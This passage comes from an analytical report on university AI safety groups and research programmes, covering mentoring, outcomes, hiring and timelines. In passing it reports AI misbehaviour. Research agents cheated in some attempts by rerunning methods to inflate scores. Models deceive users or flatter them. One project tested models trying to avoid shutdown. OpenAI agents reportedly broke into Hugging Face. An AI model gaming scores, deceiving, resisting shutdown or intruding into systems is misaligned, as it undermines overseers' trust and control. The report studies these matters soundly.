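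Inviting fellows to propose their own projects went worse, as none of them continued beyond a week or two of trial research. The group also uses a two-week work trial to choose new organisers, and says this has gone well so far. The difference may be that an organiser who passes the trial joins a team that expects her at its meetings, whereas the fellows would have had to find a mentor and keep working with nobody waiting for the result.

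The group had the same trouble with its self-study cohorts. Only two of about 40 participants stayed involved afterwards. Participants worked through the curriculum of ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, and organisers helped only when asked. The organisers concluded that they couldn't run a demanding curriculum with so little contact. In 2025, when the cohorts were new, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* had already mentioned persistent trouble with online attendance.

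The organisers now run workshops of two or three hours on single topics, one of which drew 22 fellows. They say these cost much less and do about as much for motivated people, but they give no figures, and nobody can learn in an afternoon what the full curriculum teaches over several weeks. A workshop could still be the better choice if the people who finish the curriculum would have done so without a club.

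### Professors and doctoral students as supervisors

The obvious remedy is better supervision, which the Georgia Tech group tried to arrange in 2025. The organisers wrote in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that, until then, no professors had been actively interested and only the group's most involved members had done research. In April, more than 30 students answered the group's call for researchers. By summer it had six projects under way, with faculty as mentors and experienced organisers as research managers, who keep a project moving between meetings with the mentor.

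The organisers called this arrangement promising but too new to judge. Their account of the following year also mentions six projects, mentored by organisers. Khire and colleagues don't say whether these are the same six. If they are, the professors probably did less than the group had planned; otherwise, the retrospective includes no verdict on the projects that professors supervised.

The organisers met about eight more professors in 2025–26. These meetings led to several projects, including a collaboration with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and interpretability work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Professors supervise best in fields they already know, so a group that recruits them may get research that is sounder but less relevant to safety. Work on AlphaFold, for example, could teach a student a great deal about interpretability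 even if the result never makes an AI system safer.

A doctoral student can also supervise, as Glenn Matlin does with the undergraduates he recruits from the group. He told Georgia Tech that he constantly shares his research with members and that the group keeps him up to date with other people's. His arrangement avoids some of the problems that slowed the organisers' projects. Matlin needs the work for his own research, so he has a strong reason to choose assistants carefully and check their work. The students often see an experienced researcher, though they probably have less say over the research question. The university news story that carried his account did not interview his assistants, so it is better evidence that the group helps him recruit them than that they learn much.

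Georgia Tech also says that members have published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years. That seems a lot for a group that expects two publishable outcomes from six projects of its own. Members probably write most of their papers elsewhere, in a professor's laboratory, with someone like Matlin, or through a programme such as SPAR. The university doesn't say how many of the 13 began in the group.

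### Whether to give beginners a first project

An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on the Georgia Tech group's 2025 account, argued that a first research experience is among the most valuable things a student group can offer. An impressive first-year student who has never done research has little chance of getting into SPAR, but a student group can take them on. The organiser thought this could make someone ready for a job at an AI safety organisation about a year sooner, although it would still take at least three years. Chicago's group also uses experienced organisers as research managers. It usually still needs an outside mentor, but the organiser said the mentor doesn't have to give much time.

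Georgia Tech's organisers were less convinced, replying that more than 95 per cent of the new undergraduates who ask to do research with them have already had some exposure to technical research. In their view, a student gains most from a first *published* piece of AI safety work, which can greatly shorten the time to a full-time job. They wanted to reserve research places for the best people and have them work in highly competent teams.

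The 5 per cent figure doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only students who come forward, and students with no experience may assume that a research team wouldn't want them. "Exposure" could also mean a few weeks of cleaning data for a graduate student. Research places may be easier to find at a large technical university than elsewhere, in which case each group could be right about its own campus. Neither group has followed its students long enough to show that a first project or publication made them better researchers, and Chicago's estimate of a year is one organiser's impression.

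The disagreement comes mostly from the two purposes of a project, training and results, since a group with two good supervisors can't do much of both. If the aim is training, places should go to students who have the most to learn and nowhere else to learn it. If the aim is a strong result, or a paper that will get its author hired, places should go to students who already know how to do research.

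### SPAR's publications

According to SPAR (2024), student groups at Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech originally organised the programme, and a small independent team later took it over. In spring 2023 the Berkeley group brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants for about a dozen projects. Many groups had told the Berkeley group that they struggled to find mentors and oversight for their own projects, and it hoped a shared programme would solve this.

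The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students lists three public write-ups from that round and says the list is incomplete. The mentors chose their own students, most of whom had good experience of machine learning research. The organisers then had little to do during the semester, but they were less able to notice when a project was going wrong. In a similar programme at Oxford, organisers were more active in assigning tasks.

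Today SPAR has safeguards that most clubs lack. It normally expects mentors to have as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, and it accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases. Most of the people who supervised Georgia Tech's six projects probably couldn't have been SPAR mentors under these rules. SPAR projects can also apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other expenses, and each must submit a midterm and a final report, according to SPAR's *Mentor*, a notice for applicants in 2025.

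A copy of Kairos's homepage from around the time of the autumn 2025 round credits SPAR with over 50 publications and over 800 people supported, but gives no total number of projects. Using that round's figures of 309 participants and 80 projects, it is possible to make a rough estimate:

800 people ÷ 3.9 people per project ≈ 207 projects

50 publications ÷ 207 projects ≈ 0.24 publications per project

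That would be about one publication for every four projects. But the autumn 2025 projects had hardly had time to produce anything. If the 800 people include that round's participants, leaving the round out reduces the number of projects to about 127 and raises the rate to two publications for every five projects. A project can produce more than one publication, so the share of projects that produced any could be lower than these rates suggest.

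SPAR makes a stronger claim on its website, that most projects lead to published papers or preprints (papers released before, or without, peer review). Both claims can be true if Kairos's count leaves out preprints. In that case, many projects end with a paper that no reviewer has checked. Programme leaders could clear this up by publishing a list of all past projects and what each produced, including those that produced nothing.

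SPAR's results also can't show what supervision alone would do for an ordinary club. SPAR says it requires no research experience and many participants have none, but it can be very selective. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 had 249 applications, and mentors often want very specific skills. A mentor who can choose from so many applicants should get better work than a club organiser who accepts anyone who turns up.

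Growth makes good mentoring harder to maintain. The programme offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and more than 130 in spring 2026, so the number of projects needing supervision nearly tripled in a year. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors. Student organisers do this at Chicago, but full-time staff are less likely to be unavailable during exams.

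### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams, each with a research lead, for a few weeks. It takes established academics and software engineers as well as students. The consultancy Arb Research assessed it in January 2024, in one of the few outside evaluations of a programme of this kind.

Arb Research surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 people, about a tenth of them, replied. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, the researchers also looked up the publications of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. They looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that followed from it. They then removed anyone who had already done research in AI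 or a related field.

| Evidence that the camp produced a researcher | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Same, with no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Survey respondent called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Same, if it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Sam Holton, who led the work, considered the 8 per cent the most reasonable of these and settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. He had expected to find that the camp had changed almost nobody's career. As the report acknowledges, the method can still wrongly count people who were already heading into the field. It can also miss people the camp did influence, such as an experienced machine learning researcher who moved into safety because of it.

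The report declares several conflicts of interest. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and one of them told a reader who asked that they had paid $10,000. Arb's two directors had attended the camp and have friends in its community. Holton worked independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, was also among the only four or five survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, so his answer noticeably affects that result. The report also presents him as a typical researcher whom the camp produced. The tracking data depend less on such ties, because the researchers used publication records.

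Jan Kulveit, a reader, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate together. Leech replied that the main estimates used only the online camps and probably didn't apply to the others. The estimates apply even less to a student club, which doesn't usually begin with applicants looking for a research project.

Arb's evaluation of the camp is the most careful one, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the research was good. Arb chose not to assess quality. It argued that nobody knows whether the alignment problem can be solved, and that it is often unclear whether a piece of work helps with safety or with making AI more capable. Instead, it counted what participants went on to publish and listed direct assessment of quality as a task for later.

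In the discussion below the report, commenters suggested that student projects may also train mentors. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that some MATS alumni credited AI Safety Camp and SPAR with helping them learn to lead research, and that the field's growth depends largely on people who can devise and lead useful projects. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, agreed. She said that the camp accepts less experienced leads than MATS does, so some learn on the job. She admitted that this could cause problems but thought it was working. If they are right, a mediocre project under a new mentor may still be worth running, because the mentor's next team should do better.

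### Too little outside review

Weak student work does less damage if someone competent points out its faults. Critics of AI safety say the whole field gets too little of this criticism. Many of its researchers train in programmes with a small set of funders, work with friends and publish on forums that others in the field read. An article in the magazine Transformer describes this as a parallel system for producing knowledge, in which ideas get too little scrutiny and too much research concentrates on a few topics. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of both Transformer and student groups, helped to build the system that the article criticises.

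The article gives the example of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards goals that its developers don't want. A team of critics compared this research to attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, and warned that researchers who expect to find a danger may read too much into a model's behaviour. They wanted stricter methods because they thought the risk deserved serious attention. A student is less well placed than an established researcher to avoid this kind of error. If her mentor, her readers and her likely employers all expect the same result, she may never hear a good argument against it.

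AI safety researchers reasonably reply that peer review is slow and unreliable. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when new models appear so often. Reviewers are unpaid for difficult work, and some have ChatGPT do it for them, which the machine learning conference ICML has condemned. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the important papers online before a conference begins. Academics also have their own reasons to follow fashion, as Saphra and Wiegreffe's remark about advisers and grants implies.

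The speed argument is strongest for a finding about a current model that a company or government could act on at once. Few student projects produce one, and for the rest a three-month wait does little harm. Even a poor reviewer may point out an earlier paper that did the same thing. Reviewers from natural language processing are particularly likely to catch reinvented methods, which are common in beginners' work.

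Students can get outside criticism without submitting to a conference. SPAR ends with a Demo Day, where participants present to people from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. These guests can judge whether a result matters for safety, but they belong to the same community as the mentors. A group could also ask a professor outside AI safety to read each project plan before the work begins. This would take perhaps an hour and could keep students from spending a semester on a question that somebody answered years ago.

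### What an accepted paper measures

Programmes tend to cite accepted papers because they are easy to count and someone outside the programme has approved them. Kairos mentions that two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted research from SPAR. This is good evidence that some participants can work to a professional standard. But conference reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is new, correct and clear, and don't have to consider whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

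Of the three write-ups from Berkeley's 2023 round, one tested whether language models try to avoid being shut down, and another compared methods for checking explanations of what happens inside a model. Both subjects are central to AI safety. The organisers list an acceptance only for the third, a paper on detecting misinformation that was accepted at a student workshop. A funder who counted acceptances would credit the programme for that paper and not for the other two, regardless of which was most useful.

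Acceptance also depends on persistence. If a student submits a paper to four conferences in turn, and each has a 20 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one does is 59 per cent. A student who knows that a paper will help her get a job has good reason to choose a safe question and keep submitting. Of 20 people who told Arb whether they had listed their camp project on later applications, 14 had, so most of them evidently thought it would help.

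A paper shows even less about what its student authors learned. One of four authors may have designed the experiment while another only ran the mentor's code. A student whose project failed may have learned more than either, especially if she worked out why.

Programmes could easily measure both results and training. To judge results, SPAR could take a random sample of its final reports, including those from failed projects, and ask researchers who don't know the authors whether they would use the findings. To judge training, it could ask students to find the flaws in a short research paper before the programme and in a similar one afterwards. It could also count how many mentors choose to work with the same student again. After three months of supervising a student, a mentor knows how good she is and has no reason to work with her again if she is weak. SPAR says that many mentors invite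 students back or hire them, but doesn't give a number.

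## Whether new researchers arrive in time and meet the field's needs

A first-year student who joins a group in autumn 2026 will normally graduate in 2030. If governments and AI companies make the most important decisions before then, she may finish her training too late to affect them, however good the group was. Even if she graduates in time, she could add little, because many employers already have more junior applicants than they can supervise, and AI systems are starting to do some of the work juniors used to do.

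### From first contact to useful work

Estimates of how long a newcomer takes to become useful range from five months to more than three years. Georgia Tech's organisers wrote in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that a good first-year student needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry. In a comment on that post, the University of Chicago organiser gave the longest estimate, three years or more for a first-year student with no research experience.

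Kairos gives much shorter estimates. When it began in 2024, it expected the best people in its programmes to take one to three years to have an impact. In September 2026 it revised this to five to nine months, and cited the change as a reason to spend more on student groups.

These estimates describe different people. Kairos's estimate covers its most promising participants, which it says might mean the top 30 per cent in Pathfinder and the top 10 per cent in SPAR. That is roughly 30 of Pathfinder's 100 or so organisers and 50 of SPAR's 500 or so mentees each round. Both programmes select for knowledge or skills, so most of these people had a head start on the Chicago organiser's first-year student. Kairos's figure excludes members who only take a group's introductory course.

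The estimates may also measure the time to different outcomes. The Chicago organiser counted the time to a job at a good research organisation. Kairos doesn't define impact, but it mentions that more people now canvass for political candidates who care about AI safety, which takes far less training than research.

Kairos's figure could also be too low because it is based on what people have done recently, which may leave out those who take longer. If ten people finish a programme in February, and three find work after seven months while the other seven need two years, a check in September will show an average of seven months. The average for all ten will be about 19 months. Kairos hasn't explained how it calculated its range or whether it allowed for people who hadn't yet found work.

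Some of the acceleration is probably real. Kairos attributes it mainly to urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to start sooner. Faster entry helps answer the objection that new researchers will arrive too late, but this explanation weakens Kairos's claim to credit, because people who feel such urgency may well have entered the field without a programme. People who start after seven months have also had less time to learn than those who once took two years, so their early work may be less valuable.

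A group can shorten the wait for new researchers by recruiting more graduate students. In 2025 Georgia Tech's organisers decided to market less to undergraduates and more to graduate students, because they thought most graduate students only needed to redirect research they were already doing. Of the roughly 169 people the group admitted to its courses the following year, 72 were master's or doctoral students. The organisers still saw value in recruiting first-years, partly because those who become organisers can run the group for longer.

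### How much time the forecasts leave

Two groups of forecasters give very different estimates of how much time is left, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an "automated coder" will exist. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median forecast, the date by which he thinks there is a 50% chance of reaching this point, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, another of its forecasters, moved his by a similar amount. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

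The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with a strong record of accurate forecasting about artificial general intelligence. It defines this as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median forecaster expects it in 2047.

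New human researchers could remain useful for some time after the automated coder arrives, since writing software is only part of research and no part of most policy work. They would probably stop being useful before 2050 if the experts are right about that date, because a system that meets their definition would already be better than most safety researchers. The Institute has also found that experts and skilled forecasters underestimated AI progress on several earlier tests, so 2050 may be too late an estimate. The shorter forecasts aren't very stable, as Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months.

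A simple calculation shows what is at stake for student groups:

years of useful work = years until new researchers stop mattering − years the student needs to become useful

The calculation treats every year of work as equally valuable, and its result can't fall below zero. The two-year figure is close to the AI Futures Project's dates, and the twenty-year figure is close to those of the Institute's panel.

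| Time the student needs | 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 3 years | 0 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

If only two years are left, the students who need three or five years contribute nothing. If twenty years are left, the slowest student does about four fifths as much work as the fastest. A funder who thinks these two cases equally likely should expect 10 years of work from the student who needs one year, 8.5 from the one who needs three and 7.5 from the one who needs five. The slowest student's expected work is therefore only a quarter less than the fastest's, because nearly all of each student's expected work comes from the twenty-year case.

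But a year of work may count for much more when time is short, because fewer people will be ready and important decisions will be close. If it counts ten times as much in the two-year case, the expected totals become 14.5, 8.5 and 7.5, and the fastest student's total is nearly twice the slowest's. So two funders with the same forecast can still disagree about first-year students if they place different values on a year of work done when little time is left.

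The Center for AI Safety's model applies a 20 per cent annual discount, which in effect assumes a one-in-five chance each year that further research will stop mattering. At that rate, a student who needs five years to become a researcher is worth about 41 per cent as much as one who needs one year.

The organiser from Chicago defended work with beginners by arguing that student groups have much more influence if powerful AI is at least five years away. On this view, a group should plan for the case where it can do the most good, even if its members think that case is less likely. The organiser admitted to being biased, having given short timelines a much lower probability than most other organisers did. The argument works well for an organiser, who can mostly reach only other students, but less well for a funder, who can also pay experienced people in case little time is left.

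Another response is that students can do useful work before they qualify as researchers. An organiser who brings a doctoral student into AI safety may have an effect within a year. About 12 members of Georgia Tech's group answered two US government requests for comment on AI policy in three weeks. But outsiders rarely learn whether a comment changed anything, and a funder who supports groups for this kind of work should judge them on it rather than on how many members later become researchers.

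### More applicants than places

Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, partly because of news such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If SPAR accepts 550 people, it will turn away 5,450, though weak applications account for much of the increase.

One more average applicant therefore adds almost nothing, while the value of one more strong applicant depends on who they displace. If a programme with 500 places has 400 strong applicants, an extra one replaces somebody weaker. If it has 700 strong applicants, it already turns away 200 of them, and an extra one mostly displaces somebody just as good. Kairos hasn't published figures that would show which case SPAR is closer to.

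Other fellowships seem closer to the first case. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had written about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but that many also tend to take fewer people than they have room for. These findings come from the author's unpublished research. If they are right, strong applicants are still rare enough that student groups can help by producing more of them.

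But a programme may also leave places empty because it can't tell which applicants are strong. According to the same review, staff with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. In that case, some of the strong applicants that groups produce will be rejected too, and a group could do more good by helping its best members prove what they can do. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly, or to a strong reference from a researcher they trusted. They found ordinary academic references nearly worthless, because professors call all their students brilliant. A semester on a project with a well-known researcher should therefore help a student more than a year of discussion meetings.

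Fellowships can also expand much faster than the organisations that are supposed to hire their graduates. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, which estimates that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 and that the field already has a few thousand researchers. If it has 4,000 and every fellow wanted a permanent research job within a year, the field would have to grow by at least half to employ them all. The real demand for jobs will be lower, because many fellows will go back to their degrees, some will do two fellowships and be counted twice, and several hundred are part-time participants in SPAR.

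The people MATS interviewed blamed this on a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need hardly any supervision, even when they have the money to hire more people. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counts 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on one day in June. Only 6 per cent, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had a senior title. The website, which names no author, suggests that its count may understate how hard it is to get in, because organisations fill many senior roles without advertising them. But they may also fill junior roles without advertising, for example by keeping on a research fellow,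 as Redwood Research did with Adam Kaufman, so the true share of junior openings could be higher than 6 per cent.

Experience from outside the field doesn't guarantee a job either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. If a funder moves money from students to mid-career professionals, employers may not find those professionals easier to take on.

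Kairos and Constellation believe that each additional researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top tenth. This is a serious problem for an ordinary group. If a group produces 0.7 additional careers a year, the number it needs to match a fellowship like MATS, and its members are typical of the field, it will add one researcher from the top tenth about every 14 years. A group at a leading technical university, or one that concentrates on its few best members, can hope to do better. A group that doubles its introductory course by admitting weaker applicants probably won't add top researchers any faster.

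### The shortage of generalists

Kairos and Constellation argue that generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders, are now the hardest people to find. From their own experience and what other organisations told them, they report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applications, but at most five from people who are competent, committed to the mission and familiar with AI safety.

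The paper makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It argues that more generalists would currently do more than more researchers to help the field turn its money and ideas into results, not that a generalist does more good than a researcher. It also says that organisations can hire lawyers, accountants and human resources staff from outside the field, but find it much harder to hire outsiders to manage a research programme or choose which projects to start, because these jobs depend on knowing the field well.

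Kairos and Constellation support their case by comparing training places. They count about seven fellowships for people outside research, with around 300 fellows in 2026, or roughly one non-research fellow for every seven or eight research fellows. But they estimate that a few hundred people do this kind of work today and a few thousand do research, so training is about as skewed towards research as jobs are. The comparison therefore doesn't show a shortage without the evidence from vacancies. That evidence comes from about 30 conversations with senior people and from recent hiring rounds at unnamed organisations, and Kairos and Constellation were using it to launch their own training programme.

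Still, others report the same problem. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need more people to manage research, run projects across several organisations and explain technical work to governments. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also mentions that generalists are hard to hire, though its author had been around the field for only four months and relied heavily on publications from a few organisations.

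Student groups could benefit from this shortage, because running one is practice for generalist work. That was probably true for the Georgia Tech organiser who is now chief of staff at METR. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls group organisers particularly promising hires because they gain experience and credibility long before their first job in the field.

So far, few organisers have taken this path. Kairos and Constellation counted Pathfinder among the seven programmes for people outside research, but they say the vast majority of its fellows still want to be researchers. They estimate that Pathfinder and the few field-building places on the Astra fellowship together lead to 5 to 10 generalists being hired for field-building each year. With close to 100 groups worldwide, that is at most about one hire a year for every ten groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says organisers prefer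 research because most of them study computer science or a related subject, and technical jobs usually pay better. It adds that more organisers have begun to consider field-building since Kairos started encouraging them.

The Generator Residency may increase that number. Its first cohort had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, and some worked on supporting university groups. Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents who wanted a job would find full-time work within a year of finishing, so the results won't be clear until the second half of 2027.

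The organisations also need people with more experience than a student can have. Senior operations staff are especially scarce, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and employers often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced outsiders who don't share their aims. A committed 22-year-old former organiser could be an excellent programme coordinator but still be years away from running the operations of an organisation with 50 staff.

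Kairos and Constellation answer the timing objection by arguing that motivated juniors can learn generalist work fairly quickly, so training them is worthwhile even if powerful AI is less than three years away. Learning quickly is plausible for organising events or running a small programme, where newcomers can see within weeks what went wrong, but less so for founding an organisation or choosing grants, where the results of a bad decision may take years to appear.

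If generalists are the scarcest people, a funder should focus more on the two to ten students who run a group. They learn the most about management, and a course with 80 participants may give them little more practice than one with 40. It makes sense to let them manage larger budgets and harder projects, and to ask what they do after they graduate.

### What AI does to junior research

AI systems may already be able to do some of the research that groups prepare students for. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. For each kind, five AI agents searched the literature, then proposed, tried and compared ways of training a small model to behave better. The agents worked for up to 48 hours. Their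 best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and also worked on tests the agents had never seen.

For seven of the ten, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had spent an average of two and a half years on technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, running five agents for 6.4 hours costs $128, excluding the computers used for training and the earlier literature search. Paying a person $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200.

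Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in several ways. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Some of those scores will have been high by luck. The problems also had tests that gave a quick numerical score, and the results may not carry over to research where nobody can easily tell whether an answer is right. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by running the same method again in the hope of a better score.

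The human ideas also varied widely. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea. With just six people this is weak evidence, though it suggests that agents could replace an average researcher on a task like this well before they replace the best one. That would give funders another reason to care more about exceptional members than about how many members a group has.

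In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI made the broader claim on 6 September that it had achieved its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, which it calls preliminary. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, when a student who starts university this autumn will be in her second year.

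Employers' needs could change while a student is still at university. When MATS interviewed technical teams in 2024 for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, many wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research question. In the newer interviews, organisations still wanted such people, but expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years. A student who began a four-year degree in 2024 and trained for this work will graduate in 2028, within that period. MATS hasn't checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 interviews were, so a group shouldn't rebuild its programme around the newer ones.

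Large technology companies seem unlikely to offer many alternative entry-level jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects people with a year's experience or less to make up about the same small share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies as they do now. Some experts named AI as a cause. The lack of entry-level jobs may push more computer science graduates towards AI safety fellowships, which would add applicants without adding people able to supervise them.

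The employers MATS interviewed thought that choosing good questions and judging AI-generated work would become more valuable. They found senior engineers much better than juniors at using AI tools, because juniors often accept badly designed code that seniors would notice, and others then have to rewrite it. AI agents may therefore make experienced researchers far more productive but help beginners less.

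People have usually learned to judge research by doing the junior work that AI agents are taking over. If employers stop paying for that work, students will need somewhere else to practise, and a student group can let them do it badly at first without wasting an employer's money. An organiser could ask members to reproduce a result by hand, then look for mistakes in an agent's attempt at the same task. Members could also practise proposing questions and defending them to a researcher. Georgia Tech's fellows found this harder to continue alone than the organisers had hoped.

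People early in their careers also still have important work to do. Chen and colleagues did their study during the Anthropic Fellows Program, one of the research fellowships that Kairos and Constellation counted. The agents proposed the training methods, but the researchers chose the ten problems, checked the tests by hand and worked out how to catch cheating. A student who wants to contribute in 2028 would do better to practise these tasks than to compete with agents at running experiments.

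Groups that want members to work with agents will need larger computing budgets. By August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at public prices. At that rate, a club's entire $10,000 annual budget would support one student for less than 17 days. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost only about $32 for an eight-hour day, though each also needed time on an expensive processor to train its models. A group could afford a few short projects of that kind each semester, but it would need someone experienced enough to judge the results.

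## Possible harms to students and to the field

A student group that places nobody in AI safety wastes some money and time, but critics think a group can also do harm, for example by training people who speed up AI development or by drawing students into sacrifices they come to regret. Funders accept part of this criticism. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal writes that such work can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, and give influence to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism who ran a huge financial fraud, among the substantial harms so far. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger, but she calls this an intuition and doesn't argue for it in detail.

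### Training people who speed up AI

People in the field call work that makes AI systems more powerful "capabilities" research. It uses many of the same skills as technical safety research and often pays better, so a student who learned machine learning to make AI safe may end up making it more capable. MATS lists this among the criticisms of field-building that it considers real and important.

A reader commenting on Kairos's announcement of its $50 million grant asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trained didn't help AI companies move faster. Someone who runs a university AI safety group replied that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so accidentally training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, and that Kairos's real ratio was much better than that. The reader was not persuaded and asked whether training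 one of each would speed up or slow down AI progress if progress at its current speed took nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

Suppose there are 9,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. Adding one person to each group increases the first by about 0.01 per cent and the second by 0.1 per cent, so safety research grows nine times as much in proportion. But the extra capabilities researcher still slightly speeds up progress towards more powerful AI.

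A simple model shows when the speed-up matters:

years until dangerous AI = capabilities work needed ÷ number of capabilities researchers

safety work done by then = number of safety researchers × years until dangerous AI

If a dangerous system takes 90,000 researcher-years to build, 9,000 capabilities researchers will build it in ten years, and 1,000 safety researchers will do 10,000 researcher-years of work in that time. Training one more of each means the system is built about ten hours sooner and adds about nine researcher-years of safety work. The table shows the effect of adding 500 safety researchers along with different numbers of capabilities researchers.

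| Safety researchers added | Capabilities researchers added | Years until dangerous AI | Safety work done by then (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 62 | 9.9 | 14,900 |
| 500 | 500 | 9.5 | 14,200 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 6.7 | 10,000 |

If the danger depends only on how much safety research people finish in time, the group organiser is right, and the ratio between the two kinds of researcher is what matters. A programme can then train up to nine capabilities researchers for each safety researcher without doing harm. But legislatures and treaty negotiators also need time, and 500 more safety researchers don't make them work faster. For someone who thinks the world mainly needs time, the third row is six months worse than the first, however much research it contains. If any acceleration is unacceptable, no ratio can justify training even one capabilities researcher.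 The reader seems to have been closer to this view, since they suggested that political work might be the real bottleneck.

The model probably overestimates the acceleration. AI progress also depends on computing power, so 1 per cent more researchers may not bring 1 per cent more progress. The reader also said that many people want capabilities jobs for the salaries. If so, a group member who takes one mostly displaces another applicant, as in safety jobs with many good applicants. Displacement would then reduce both the harm from capabilities jobs and the benefit from safety jobs.

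A more difficult objection is that some safety research speeds up AI development. One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that methods for making today's systems behave reliably may help companies advance AI but fail on the much more powerful systems that people fear. If so, sorting people into "safety" and "capabilities" by job title misses part of the harm.

### Where alumni work

MATS has the best data on this. In the 2024 survey that utilistrutil reported, 49 per cent of the 72 respondents were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to), and one person (1.4 per cent) on capabilities. The report originally gave the capabilities figure as 7 per cent because it wrongly included two people from later cohorts and two who had replied late. Including the two late replies would make it about 4 per cent, but MATS thought that misleading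 because others had also replied late.

Three people from the cohorts it covered chose "capabilities". Two said they worked at Anthropic, at least one of them on the pretraining team, which handles the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The third said they worked at an incubator, on start-ups meant to improve safety. People on companies' safety teams generally chose "alignment", and some chose both.

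Someone from MATS later gave a less favourable ratio in a comment on Bergal's essay, saying that MATS's longer-term career data show about eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. The survey's ratio was 35 to one, without counting independent researchers. More than half of the alumni had not answered the survey, and people who had left for capabilities work may have been less keen to tell a safety programme about it. Even so, eight to one corresponds to the second row of the table, where 500 new safety researchers bring dangerous AI forward by less than a month. The same commenter thought that one typical new safety researcher probably makes up for about a hundred new capabilities researchers, but did not explain that figure. The commenter also considered ten a reasonable guess, which is close to what the model gives.

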